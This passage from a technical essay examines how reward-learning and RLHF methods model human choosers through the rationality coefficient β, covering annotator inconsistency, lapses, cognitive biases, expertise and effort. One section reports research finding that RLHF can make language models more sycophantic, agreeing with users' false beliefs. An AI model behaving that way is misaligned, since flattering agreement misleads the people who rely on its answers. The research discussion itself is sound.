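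If equality has 90% of the weight, the choices look like those of someone who cares only about family and whose β is a tenth of its real value. A learner that fits these choices perfectly will give both goods to the family member. More comparisons of this kind cannot correct the error, because the answers carry no information about how much the person cares about equality.

### Answers with no preference behind them

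In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey question, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated on several political issues. He concluded that many respondents had no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotation for RLHF has the same problem, especially when the questions are about values. They divide annotators' responses into four types:

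- Non-attitudes, such as the three ratings of the greeting, carry no information about values, and developers should exclude them or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences are judgments that people make on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another. Better questions may help here.
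- Measurement artefacts come from the task or from careless reading. An annotator gave 47 points, and on another occasion 1 point, to a reply that only repeated the user's words.
- Genuine preferences are suitable for training, even if the person's view has not fully settled.

The researchers applied these types to 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, in which an annotator had scored two identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, these shares don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. They also could not observe anyone's state of mind. They classified a response as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a reasonable preference about its content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings,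 thanks and similar exchanges were in that group.

Their larger analysis uses *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US-based annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Some prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

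Ghafouri and colleagues compare annotators using an *inconsistency ratio*, which is the variance of a person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings within the theme are as scattered as a random selection. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The paper reports that removing annotators with high ratios flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

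That figure may overstate the effect of filtering annotators by consistency. The paper's appendix, which simulates panels of five annotators, reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The percentage fits either 17 prompts out of about 91 or both counts together out of about 150. If the total is 150, keeping the more consistent half flipped only about 11%. Some prompts near the dividing line would probably also flip if a random half of the annotators voted.

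The ratio is also an indirect measure, because it compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator who rates dangerous questions about privacy differently from harmless ones gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all near 100, but may well be more careful. The repeated and reworded items are therefore better evidence of inconsistency than the ratio.

The annotators' traits did not usefully predict the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, among other traits, in 97 annotators. In their model, the variance between themes was 4.5 times the variance between annotators. If the ratio tracks consistency at all, a single β for each annotator would miss much of what makes answers erratic, because the theme matters more than the person. Developers also couldn't solve the problem by recruiting a particular kind of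 annotator.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that a random-utility model treats a non-attitude, or a reaction to the wording, the same way.

The annotator who picked A 70 times in 100 is very unlikely to have chosen evenly at random, because a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 attempts. But if A was always on the left, a habit of picking the left-hand reply 70% of the time would explain the count just as well. The learner can check this by swapping the replies' positions half the time. A's share would stay above 50% if the annotator preferred A, but would fall to about 50% if the habit were the only cause.

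## Cognitive noise, lapses and systematic bias

The oldest interpretation of β is that the chooser has a definite reward for each option and makes random mistakes. The annotator who picked A 70 times in 100 then prefers A, and would take back the 30 choices of B if someone pointed them out. A low β means the person often makes mistakes, even when the options differ a good deal in value. An assistant should therefore send A every time, because copying the annotator's 70/30 split would copy the mistakes.

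The softmax rule describes such mistakes correctly only if they become rarer as the reward gap grows and each is independent of the others. Real mistakes often meet neither condition.

### Noise in judging

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, observed that a person gives different answers when comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary around a most common value. The person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in quality between the specimens grows.

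Thurstone's law gives the gap in quality between A and B as

gap = z × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A) σ(B))

Here z is the share of judgments in favour of A, converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The two σ terms are the spreads of the impressions, and r is the correlation between them. Thurstone's example of a positive correlation is a judge in a generous mood, who sees both specimens as a little better than usual, so the shifts partly cancel when the judge compares them. If both spreads and the gap are 1, the judge picks A 76% of the time when r is 0 and 84% of the time when r is 0.5.

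The amount of noise in a comparison therefore depends on the pair as well as the person, since ambiguous specimens have a wider spread than clear ones. Only the simplest of Thurstone's five cases has a single noise level for all pairs. It assumes that all spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". A learner that uses one β for all of an annotator's comparisons makes much the same simplification.

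### Lapses

Some mistakes don't depend on how close the options are. A person who stops paying attention, or forgets which button stands for which answer, can get even the easiest comparison wrong. Perception researchers call these lapses, and *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* treats each answer as coming either from a judgment of the stimulus or from a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the stimulus.

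Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made a similar allowance in an early RLHF system. Contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one or two seconds, an average answer took three to five seconds, and each contractor judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task. The system assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered completely at random. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption puts a floor of 5% under the error rate:

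P(A) = 0.9 × (softmax probability of A) + 0.05

At β = 1, the two kinds of mistake combine as follows:

| Reward gap | Wrong answers under softmax | Wrong answers if 10% are random | β inferred if the learner ignores lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 0.29 |

Lapses make little difference to close comparisons, but they cause nearly all the mistakes on easy ones. At a gap of 6, they raise the error rate about twentyfold. The last column divides the log-odds by the gap, which is how a learner with no lapse term would infer β. The inferred β falls by two thirds even though the chooser's judgment is equally good in every row.

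A lapse term also limits how far one accidental choice can mislead a learner. A learner might initially think it equally likely that A is better by 6 and that B is better by 6. If the chooser then picks B by accident, the learner's odds in favour of B become 403 to 1 with β = 1 and no lapses, but only 18 to 1 with the lapse term. However large the gap, no single answer can push those odds beyond 19 to 1 with the lapse term. Lowering β to 0.48 would give the same protection at a gap of 6, but it would also weaken the evidence from close comparisons, where lapses matter little. At a gap of 1, a single choice would shift the odds by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.4 under β = 1 and the lapse term.

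Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they chose 10%, and it may have been a guess. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out the missing explanation and estimates the rate from data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from comparisons, gives its simulated teachers both a β and a separate probability of reversing an answer. Reversing 5% of answers has exactly the same effect as making 10% of them random.

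A learner can't identify a single lapse from the answer, or estimate the lapse rate from one pair. The annotator's 70 choices of A out of 100 are consistent with any lapse rate from zero to 60%. At 60%, the annotator answers at random 60 times, choosing each reply 30 times, and picks A the other 40 times. At 10%, the log-odds of the attentive answers are 0.96, slightly more than the 0.85 the learner would infer if it assumed no lapses.

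*Psychophysical measurements in children* describes the usual remedy of mixing in "catch trials" so easy that an attentive person should get them right. For an annotator, this could be a good answer paired with a string of random letters. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* cautions that errors on the easiest items tested may still come from poor perception, so it counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however easy the items became. To estimate this lapse rate, the learner needs items at several levels of difficulty.

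### Mistakes that repeat

Valuation noise and lapses both average out if they are independent across comparisons, so after enough comparisons the better option has been chosen more often. Many human mistakes don't average out, because people repeat them.

The best-known example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Asking a thousand more people would not correct the error, because most of them would also choose the wrong answer.

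Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Given that the person wants a short walk, a softmax model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's mistake as a separate accident. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the rule to *policies*, where a policy says what the person does in every situation:

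P(π) is proportional to exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The person keeps the same policy, so what they did yesterday is evidence about what they will do today. After four days on route A, this model predicts route A again.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary softmax model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, although it learned about each player only from a game of less than three minutes. These results are strong evidence against independent errors, at least in this game. The reward in Overcooked was known, so the experiments did not test whether the policy model helps a learner discover an unknown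 reward, though Laidlaw and Dragan expect it would.

When the reward is unknown, persistence makes repeated behaviour much weaker evidence of what a person prefers. Suppose a learner doesn't know which of two routes the person prefers, and the log-odds of choosing the preferred one are 2. If the person chose A independently on each of four days, those choices would make it 2,981 times as likely that they prefer A as that they prefer B. If the person chose once and then followed habit, the four days count as a single choice and the ratio is only 7.4.

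The order of answers can show whether they depend on one another. If an annotator's 70 choices of A and 30 of B were independent, they should form about 43 runs of identical answers. Seventy As followed by thirty Bs would form only two, which would suggest that something had changed, such as the annotator growing tired. A bias that was present throughout would not show up in the order. Suppose the annotator prefers A on reflection, with log-odds of 0.85, but B's more confident tone adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing B. The annotator then picks A only 34% of the time. After 100 choices in that proportion, even the cautious learner from earlier, which assumes β = 0.1 and a gap of one unit either way, would assign a 96% probability to B being better.

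Hiring more annotators helps only if their mistakes differ. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse one example, language models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. If annotators systematically favour agreement, a Bradley–Terry model can learn to reward it. Training then makes the language model more sycophantic, at least when it changes the model only slightly and replies that agree receive higher rewards on average than replies that correct the user. In their experiments, such differences in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

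Shared working conditions might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could make annotators favour emotionally validating replies. In one of their illustrations, 20% of answers come from people in such a state, which raises their probability of choosing a given reply by 15 percentage points. A reply that would have won half the time then wins 53% of the time, however many annotators there are. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent people. The arithmetic applies to any shared bias, but these numbers are invented, and there is no direct evidence yet that stress shifts RLHF preferences in this way.

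### Fitting β to a biased chooser

A learner without a model of the bias might still do better by choosing β carefully. Ghosal and colleagues test this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people with one of three biases moving through grids of coloured cells. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moments, and some over- or underestimated the chance of a good outcome.

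The learner first observed each simulated person pursuing four known reward functions, with five responses for each, and chose the β that fitted best. It then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five new responses. When the responses were demonstrations, the fitted β led to better decisions than β = 1 for the short-sighted and intensity-focused people. Fitting β didn't help with the optimists and pessimists. A learner given an exact model of the bias often did much better than one using either value of β.

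Part of the explanation is how well β transfers from one reward to another. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever reward they pursued, so a value measured on a known reward was still right for an unknown one. It varied more for optimists and pessimists. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, no reward function made the softmax rule match the behaviour well. Under extreme short-sightedness, the rule matched closely, but about equally well for all the rewards, so the learner couldn't identify the correct one despite the good fit.

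Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven human participants. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. But the controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery, so many of the mistakes were probably slips of the kind that β describes well, and the study provides less evidence about cognitive biases. The researchers warn against treating all human behaviour as noisy-rational.

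Chan and colleagues found a more negative result in their simulations. A learner that assumed β = 10 when the person was biased could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The two findings are compatible because a learner using β = 10 becomes very confident in whatever it wrongly infers, while a fitted β can be low enough to prevent this overconfidence.

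### Discounting an answer or correcting it

A lower β can only make the learner rely less on a biased answer. Identifying the direction of the error takes a model of the bias.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a person can walk to a nearby reward or a more distant one. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so doesn't see the distant reward and goes to the nearby one. A noisy-rational learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. A lower β would weaken this inference. A learner that is given the person's planning horizon infers only that the nearby reward is worth having, and the distant reward's value remains uncertain.

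The bias of the annotator who is swayed by confident wording is just as simple to correct. This annotator picks A 34% of the time, so the log-odds of A are −0.65. If the learner has an estimate that B's confident tone lowers these log-odds by 1.5, it can add 1.5 back and recover the original 0.85 in favour of A. It could get this estimate by showing the annotator a confident and a hesitant version of the same answer and finding that they pick the confident one 82% of the time. Lowering a fixed β can't correct the bias, because it only enlarges the inferred gap in favour of B.

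A known bias can even make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. Chan and colleagues simulated a car merging into traffic, with four possible settings for how much the driver cared about speed and other goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about which setting was correct. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead merged normally under some settings, but left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. A learner that knew the driver's planning horizon typically gave the correct setting a probability of 50% for three steps, 44% for five and 25% for seven, which is no better than guessing.

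In the smaller random problems, every bias tested except a form of loss aversion was more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. This advantage depends on a precise model of the bias, so it doesn't mean that biased people are easy to learn from. In many cases, though, a learner with a rough model still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it didn't know the strength of the bias or used the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness. But all of these people were simulated. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody can look up their true rewards to check the result.

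### A separate β for every answer

Some researchers look for a middle course, in which β varies with the circumstances. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s) of the situation s, so that a person can be reliable in some situations and erratic in others. Horter and colleagues go further in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* and give every answer its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen reply reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

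β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An answer with D = 0.2 then has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002, so the learner almost ignores it.

The researchers tested this on a collection of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a correct reply and a biased one. No people took part. The researchers generated the preference labels themselves, and for each question three labels favoured the biased reply and one favoured the correct reply. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model:

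| Language model | Correct answers on test questions |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same β for every answer | about 1.7% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each answer | 67.6% |

None of the fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1) did noticeably better than the others, as the softmax rule implies. When three out of four labels favour the biased reply, the best-fitting log-odds for that reply are ln(3), or about 1.10, so the fitted reward gap is 1.10/β. A smaller β widens this gap, but the biased reply still has the higher reward. Training then pushes the language model towards that reply, so a 75% majority in the labels becomes a bias in nearly every answer. Assigning β at random also failed, because it did not favour the correct labels.

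When β varies by answer, one correct label can outweigh three biased ones. Starting from a reward gap of zero, each label moves the estimate towards the reply it favours, with a strength proportional to its β. The correct reply therefore ends up with the higher reward if its label's β is larger than the sum of the other three βs. With a β of 0.998 for the correct label and 0.002 for each biased one, the best-fitting gap is about 5.6 in favour of the correct reply. When the ratio of biased to correct labels was raised to five to one, 53.5% of the language model's answers were still correct.

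The judge has to assess the chosen reply as well as whether the question is tricky. On a smaller set of 205 questions, a β based only on the question gave 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed β of 1, while a β based on the chosen reply gave 54.6%. A β based only on the question is the same for every label on that question, so on a tricky question the biased majority still determines the answer. Lerner's β(s) would have the same limitation wherever most answers in a situation are biased.

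A β that depends on the chosen reply is no longer a property of the chooser. In the example with a gap of 5.6, the formula gives a 99.6% probability of choosing the correct reply and a 49.7% probability of choosing the biased one. These add up to 149%, so they can't describe anyone's choices. β here determines how much weight each answer gets. The method is closer to filtering the data than to modelling a bias, and it needs some correct labels to remain afterwards.

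The method also needs a judge that can recognise the bias. In the main experiment, the judge picked out the more biased reply 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85% of the time, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. This takes little labelling, but someone has to know which biases to look for and which replies are correct.

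Horter and colleagues acknowledge a "risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule what people explicitly chose, but say they do this only where long-established psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but a weaker one for an annotator who picks the confident reply. The annotator may be choosing against their better judgment or may simply like confident replies, and their choices would look the same either way. It would be safer to show annotators the answers the judge has flagged and ask whether they stand by them before giving those answers a β near zero.

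## Expertise as a trait of the chooser

An annotator may stand by a wrong answer because they do not know enough to see the mistake. On the expertise reading, all choosers aim at one shared reward, and β differs between people because some recognise this reward better than others. The choice rule stays the same, except that each person i has their own coefficient, β_i.

On this reading, the annotator who picked A 70 times in 100 can only partly tell that A is better. Suppose a colleague picks A 95 times in 100 on the same pair. The colleague's log-odds are 2.94 and the annotator's are 0.85, so the colleague's β is about 3.5 times as high. The learner can calculate this ratio without knowing the reward gap between A and B, because the gap cancels. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that values of β estimated from the same pair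 share a common scale, and that the learner can calculate the values themselves if it also knows the gap. A shared reward therefore removes part of the ambiguity in the scaling proof. But the estimates can be rough. In a simulation with two choosers whose βs were 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller β.

### A doctor, a layperson and two diners

The reading has three premises: people share a target, their skill is a stable trait, and their errors have no consistent direction. A shared target is plausible when a doctor and a layperson choose between answers to medical questions. Both want the answer that would help the patient, and the layperson would probably change many of their choices after learning the relevant medicine. A shared target is less plausible when they choose the kinder answer or the one that is easier to follow, since the layperson may be the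 better judge or may want something else.

The assumption that a person's expertise is stable across topics is harder to defend. A skin specialist may know little about heart drugs, and a layperson who is a lawyer may understand a question about sick pay better than the doctor does. A single β for each person averages over the topics they happened to see.

The premise about errors can fail badly when people share a misconception, as in the Linda problem. If β is never negative, the model predicts that even the least skilled person picks the better of two answers at least half the time. Suppose a layperson picks an answer recommending antibiotics for a cold over the correct answer 80% of the time. The log-odds of the correct answer are then −1.39, which requires a negative β.

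One diner might pick the spicier restaurant 80% of the time while another picks the milder one 80% of the time. Their habits may be stable, but they have no common target, and no instruction would make their choices converge.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three models of the annotator's role, which can help designers decide whether annotators share a common target. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. They share a target if they extend the designers' judgments or provide evidence about facts. If they are there to show what a population prefers, or to decide on its behalf, designers have no reason to expect agreement. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing one of the three models for each. For medical answers,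 a learner could then weight annotators by expertise when they judge accuracy and equally when they judge tone.

### What a less reliable rater can teach

If the premises hold and everyone's β is known, the learner can give more weight to people who judge better. But putting every question to the person with the highest β is often the wrong choice when the goal is to estimate the size of a reward gap.

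The *Fisher information* measures how much one comparison tells the learner about the gap. For a rater with coefficient β who picks the better option with probability p, it equals

β² p(1 − p)

The variance of the estimated gap between two options is roughly 1 divided by the total information, so a rater whose answers each carry twice the information needs half as many comparisons for the same precision. A higher β adds information by making the log-odds respond more strongly to a change in the gap, but it also removes information by pushing p, the probability of choosing the better option, towards 1, where answers are so predictable that they reveal little about the size of the gap.

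| Reward gap | Rater | Better option chosen | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β = 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 1 | β = 0.25 | 56% | 0.0154 |
| 6 | β = 1 | 99.8% | 0.0025 |
| 6 | β = 0.25 | 82% | 0.0093 |

At a gap of 1, one comparison by the rater with β = 1 gives as much information as about 13 by the rater with β = 0.25. At a gap of 6, a comparison by the less reliable rater gives almost four times as much information as one by the more reliable rater. The two are equally informative at a gap of about 4.4.

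For example, over a hundred comparisons at a gap of 6, the reliable rater has a 78% chance of making no mistakes, in which case the learner can infer that the gap is large but not how large. The other rater will make about 18 mistakes, and from their number the learner can estimate the gap with a standard error of about one unit, provided it already knows that this rater's β is 0.25. But if the learner only needs to know which option is better, the more reliable rater is more informative at every gap.

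*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in simulations. A learner asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants to find out how much people care about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It could put each question to any of 21 simulated people, whose known βs were spread evenly from 0 to 4. The learner did better when it asked whichever person was expected to improve its beliefs most than when it always asked the person with the highest β. With this strategy, it began with highly reliable people, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to find out how much each feature mattered.

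This result probably depends heavily on the size of the gaps. With the ranges Barnett and colleagues used, a typical gap was about 30 units, so even a person with β = 1 would hardly ever err. The best success rate here is 92%, as it was for estimating a gap earlier, and at a gap of 30 that corresponds to a β of only 0.08. Comparisons between language model replies tend to be much closer. If InstructGPT's labellers were all equally reliable and every pair equally hard, their 72.6% agreement would mean that each picked the better reply about 84% of the time. That is below 92%, so a more reliable labeller would be more informative on such pairs.

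A very unreliable rater can also be the most informative in theory but require too many answers to be useful in practice. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends research papers and can consult professors with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. They note that the professor with β = 0.01 sometimes gives the system more information than the one with β = 50, who almost never errs. This is true when two papers differ by 3 points, but the system would need about 40,000 answers from the erratic professor to reduce the standard error to one point.

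Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the information formula to choose the rater and the pair of replies together. They prove that the rater with the highest β is not always the most informative here either. In one simulation with 1,000 answers, choosing the pair well reduced the error in the learned reward more than choosing the rater well did. The error was 3.30 with both chosen at random, 2.16 with only the rater chosen well, 1.48 with only the pair chosen well, and 1.25 with both chosen well.

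The benefit was smaller on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. When the learned reward picked the best of several replies, its picks had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100 with the full method and 68.7 with random selection. With larger batches of questions, the difference was about half a point.

### From one number to many

Researchers soon stopped assuming that a person is equally reliable about everything. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes β a function of the question. Each simulated teacher has a speciality where β is highest, and β falls along a bell curve as questions get further from it. Some questions fall between specialities, and no teacher answers them well.

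They tested this with four simulated teachers on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Picking the teacher with the highest β for each question, instead of a random teacher, raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task. The pole scores varied widely over only five runs, so the walking result is more reliable.

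This is consistent with the finding that less reliable people can be more informative, because Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared the best specialist only with a random choice. Many of the randomly chosen teachers would have known almost nothing about the question. The experiment also gave the system each teacher's β, which they note nobody can observe directly in a real person.

Lerner lets β depend on the situation, through the function β(s) described earlier. In the model, behaviour depends only on the product of β(s) and the cost of each situation. With only one person to observe, the learner can swap the two factors and predict the same behaviour, so the data don't show which is the cost and which is the skill. Lerner therefore needs several people who share a goal, and argues that a shared goal is a fair assumption when everyone gets the same clearly stated task. The planned experiments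 on human data produced no results, so the method is still mostly a proposal.

Liu and colleagues give each person a separate β for each topic. To apply this to PRISM, they sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, which makes 308 values of β. They fixed β at 1 in the first topic for all 14 groups so that the remaining values would be identifiable. But with a shared reward, fixing one value is enough to set the scale. Fixing all 14 assumes that every group judges the first topic equally well. If one group is worse at it, the error will distort that group's β in every other topic.

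In their later survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 model that predicts β from an annotator's background, including demographic information. This approach needs fewer parameters and would let a learner estimate β for new annotators before seeing their answers. But it works only if background predicts reliability, and the evidence for that is poor. Annotators' traits did not usefully predict how inconsistent they were, as discussed in the section on inner conflict.

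Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adds indirect evidence from 1,394 PRISM annotators. Raj fitted each person's scores as a straight line,

score = slope × reward + offset

and tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency explained the differences between people. Only the link between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. Slopes and offsets measure how people use a rating scale, so this isn't a direct test of expertise. It does suggest another source of error, however. Someone who gives every reply between 40 and 60 points will look like a weak judge to a learner that takes small differences in score as a sign of low β, even if they rank every reply correctly. Turning the scores into comparisons avoids this, because a positive slope never changes which of two replies scores higher.

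### What is left of the trait

If β can take any value for each person and question, the ambiguity in the scaling proof applies to each question separately, and the learner cannot infer the size of any gap. The only remaining claim is that everyone leans towards the same option on each question.

Expertise can still be a trait of the person if β varies in a more orderly way, as the person's ability multiplied by the clarity of the question. The ratio between two people's log-odds is then the same on every question. If a doctor picks the better answer 90% of the time on one pair and a layperson 63%, the ratio is 4 to 1. On a harder pair where the doctor picks the better answer 75% of the time, the layperson should pick it about 57% of the time. A learner can check this with repeated or similar questions. Even if the pattern holds, the learner can't separate clarity from the reward gap, so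 a clear question about something minor looks the same as an obscure question about something important.

If the doctor is better on medicine and the lawyer on employment rights, the ratio changes with the topic, and there is no general trait to measure. β then describes how well one person judges one kind of question compared with someone else. This helps the learner decide whom to ask, but gives it no reason to trust a person's choices on topics where it hasn't tested them.

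### Learning expertise from labels alone

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate expertise without any correct answers to check against. They train a language model on labels from several annotators and learn a value β_i for each annotator at the same time. If a question has K options, the probability that annotator i gives label y is

β_i × (the model's probability of y) + (1 − β_i)/K

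This β_i is the probability that the annotator answers according to the model instead of guessing at random, so it isn't the β of the softmax rule. In the terms of the previous section, 1 − β_i is a lapse rate.

In the main simulations, three annotators gave the right answer with probabilities such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The learned values ranked them correctly on all five question sets and for all three mixtures of annotators. On the four sets with at least three options, annotators who were right 90% of the time got values between 0.81 and 0.99. On the set with two options, the estimate for a reliable annotator fell to 0.28. The formula should give about 0.8 there, because guessing would add another 10 percentage points of correct answers.

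Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that guessing and answering are hard to tell apart when there are only two options, as in most RLHF comparisons. But the simulation was also unusually difficult. In the hardest mixture, two of the three annotators were right only 10% of the time on two-option questions, which is far worse than guessing. A language model that always gave the wrong answer would have fitted the three annotators' labels better than a perfect one, because it would have agreed with two annotators instead of one.

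The medium-sized model still reached 66% accuracy on this task, probably because it could already produce some of the correct answers before training. When the annotators' values adapted more slowly, its accuracy fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. So the correct ranking seems to have depended on the model's starting point as well as the labels.

The method also worked with real annotators. On three datasets with large differences between annotators, it beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. On a fourth, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it made almost no difference. The researchers had built the pools from the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels, so an ordinary pool would probably benefit less. In two of the three datasets, annotators judged whether online comments were toxic or amounted to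 a personal attack. People can disagree about that without being careless or ignorant, but the researchers counted departures from the reference label as errors.

### When a minority looks incompetent

The main objection to the expertise reading is that it treats minority views as incompetence. Suppose 60 annotators pick A 90% of the time and the other 40 pick B 90% of the time. The two groups are equally consistent but want different things. If the learner assumes that all annotators share one reward and that β can't be negative, it assigns A the higher reward and sets β to 0 for all 40 people in the minority, as it did for two of the three annotators in the earlier example.

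Dismissing the minority also exaggerates the group's preference for A. A wins 58% of all the votes, so a learner that pools them, which amounts to ranking replies by a vote tally known as the Borda count, would infer log-odds of 0.32. A learner that dismisses the minority infers 2.20, the log-odds within the majority, so a model meant to handle differences between people makes a divided group look almost unanimous.

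Allowing negative βs would make matters worse. The minority would get the majority's β with a minus sign, so each of their choices of B would count as evidence for A. That makes sense if the minority believes a medical myth, but it is absurd if they like mild food.

A learner that also chooses whom to ask can make the error permanent, because it will stop consulting people to whom it assigns a β of 0 and never see the answers that might correct its estimate. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely and exclude their perspectives. They suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness rules for who gets asked. These measures help, but they don't show whether a group with a low β is mistaken or has different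 values.

The best reply to the objection is to measure expertise on questions with an agreed answer. Everyone judges the same set of gold-standard items, such as pairs in which one answer gives a dangerous dose of a common drug. The learner estimates each person's β from these items and keeps it fixed for the contested ones. A person who knows the facts but has unusual preferences then keeps a high β, so the learner can't attribute their disagreement to poor judgment.

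This is a good reply for factual questions, provided the test has enough items on each topic. Someone who gets 45 out of 50 right could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%, or log-odds from about 1.3 to 3.1. Fifty items on each of 22 topics would mean 1,100 questions per person.

The test questions also need factual answers. Coyne points out that testing annotators against labels written by the designers treats the annotators as an extension of the designers. If the questions ask which reply is more offensive, a high score shows that a person shares the designers' sense of offence, and the minority is again scored as less expert. With factual questions, the test can show when differences in expertise no longer explain a disagreement. If two people both know the relevant medicine and still consistently prefer different answers, they probably want different things from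 an answer, and the learner should stop fitting one reward to both.

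## Effort and the cost of thinking

On the effort reading, β depends on how much thought the chooser puts in. Someone who knows the relevant medicine can still skim the answers, so one person's β may be high when a mistake would be serious and low at the end of a long shift. On this view, the annotator who picked A 70 times in 100 could have picked it almost every time by reading more carefully, but didn't think it was worth the effort.

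As on the cognitive-noise reading, this annotator prefers A, and an assistant should send A every time. But if people think harder when more is at stake, a learner can also take the thirty careless choices of B as evidence that the annotator saw little at stake.

### The price of precision

Jeon and colleagues derive the softmax rule from a chooser who accepts an average reward ε below the best available. Many patterns of choice produce this shortfall, and they select the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy, which is the softmax rule. As ε grows, β falls from infinity when ε is zero to zero when ε equals the loss from choosing at random.

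If A is better than B by one unit, an annotator who picks B 30% of the time loses 0.3 units on average, which corresponds to a β of 0.85. The same tolerance for loss gives a different β when the gap changes. If the gap were 10 units and the annotator still accepted an average loss of 0.3, they would pick B only 3% of the time, and β would be 0.35.

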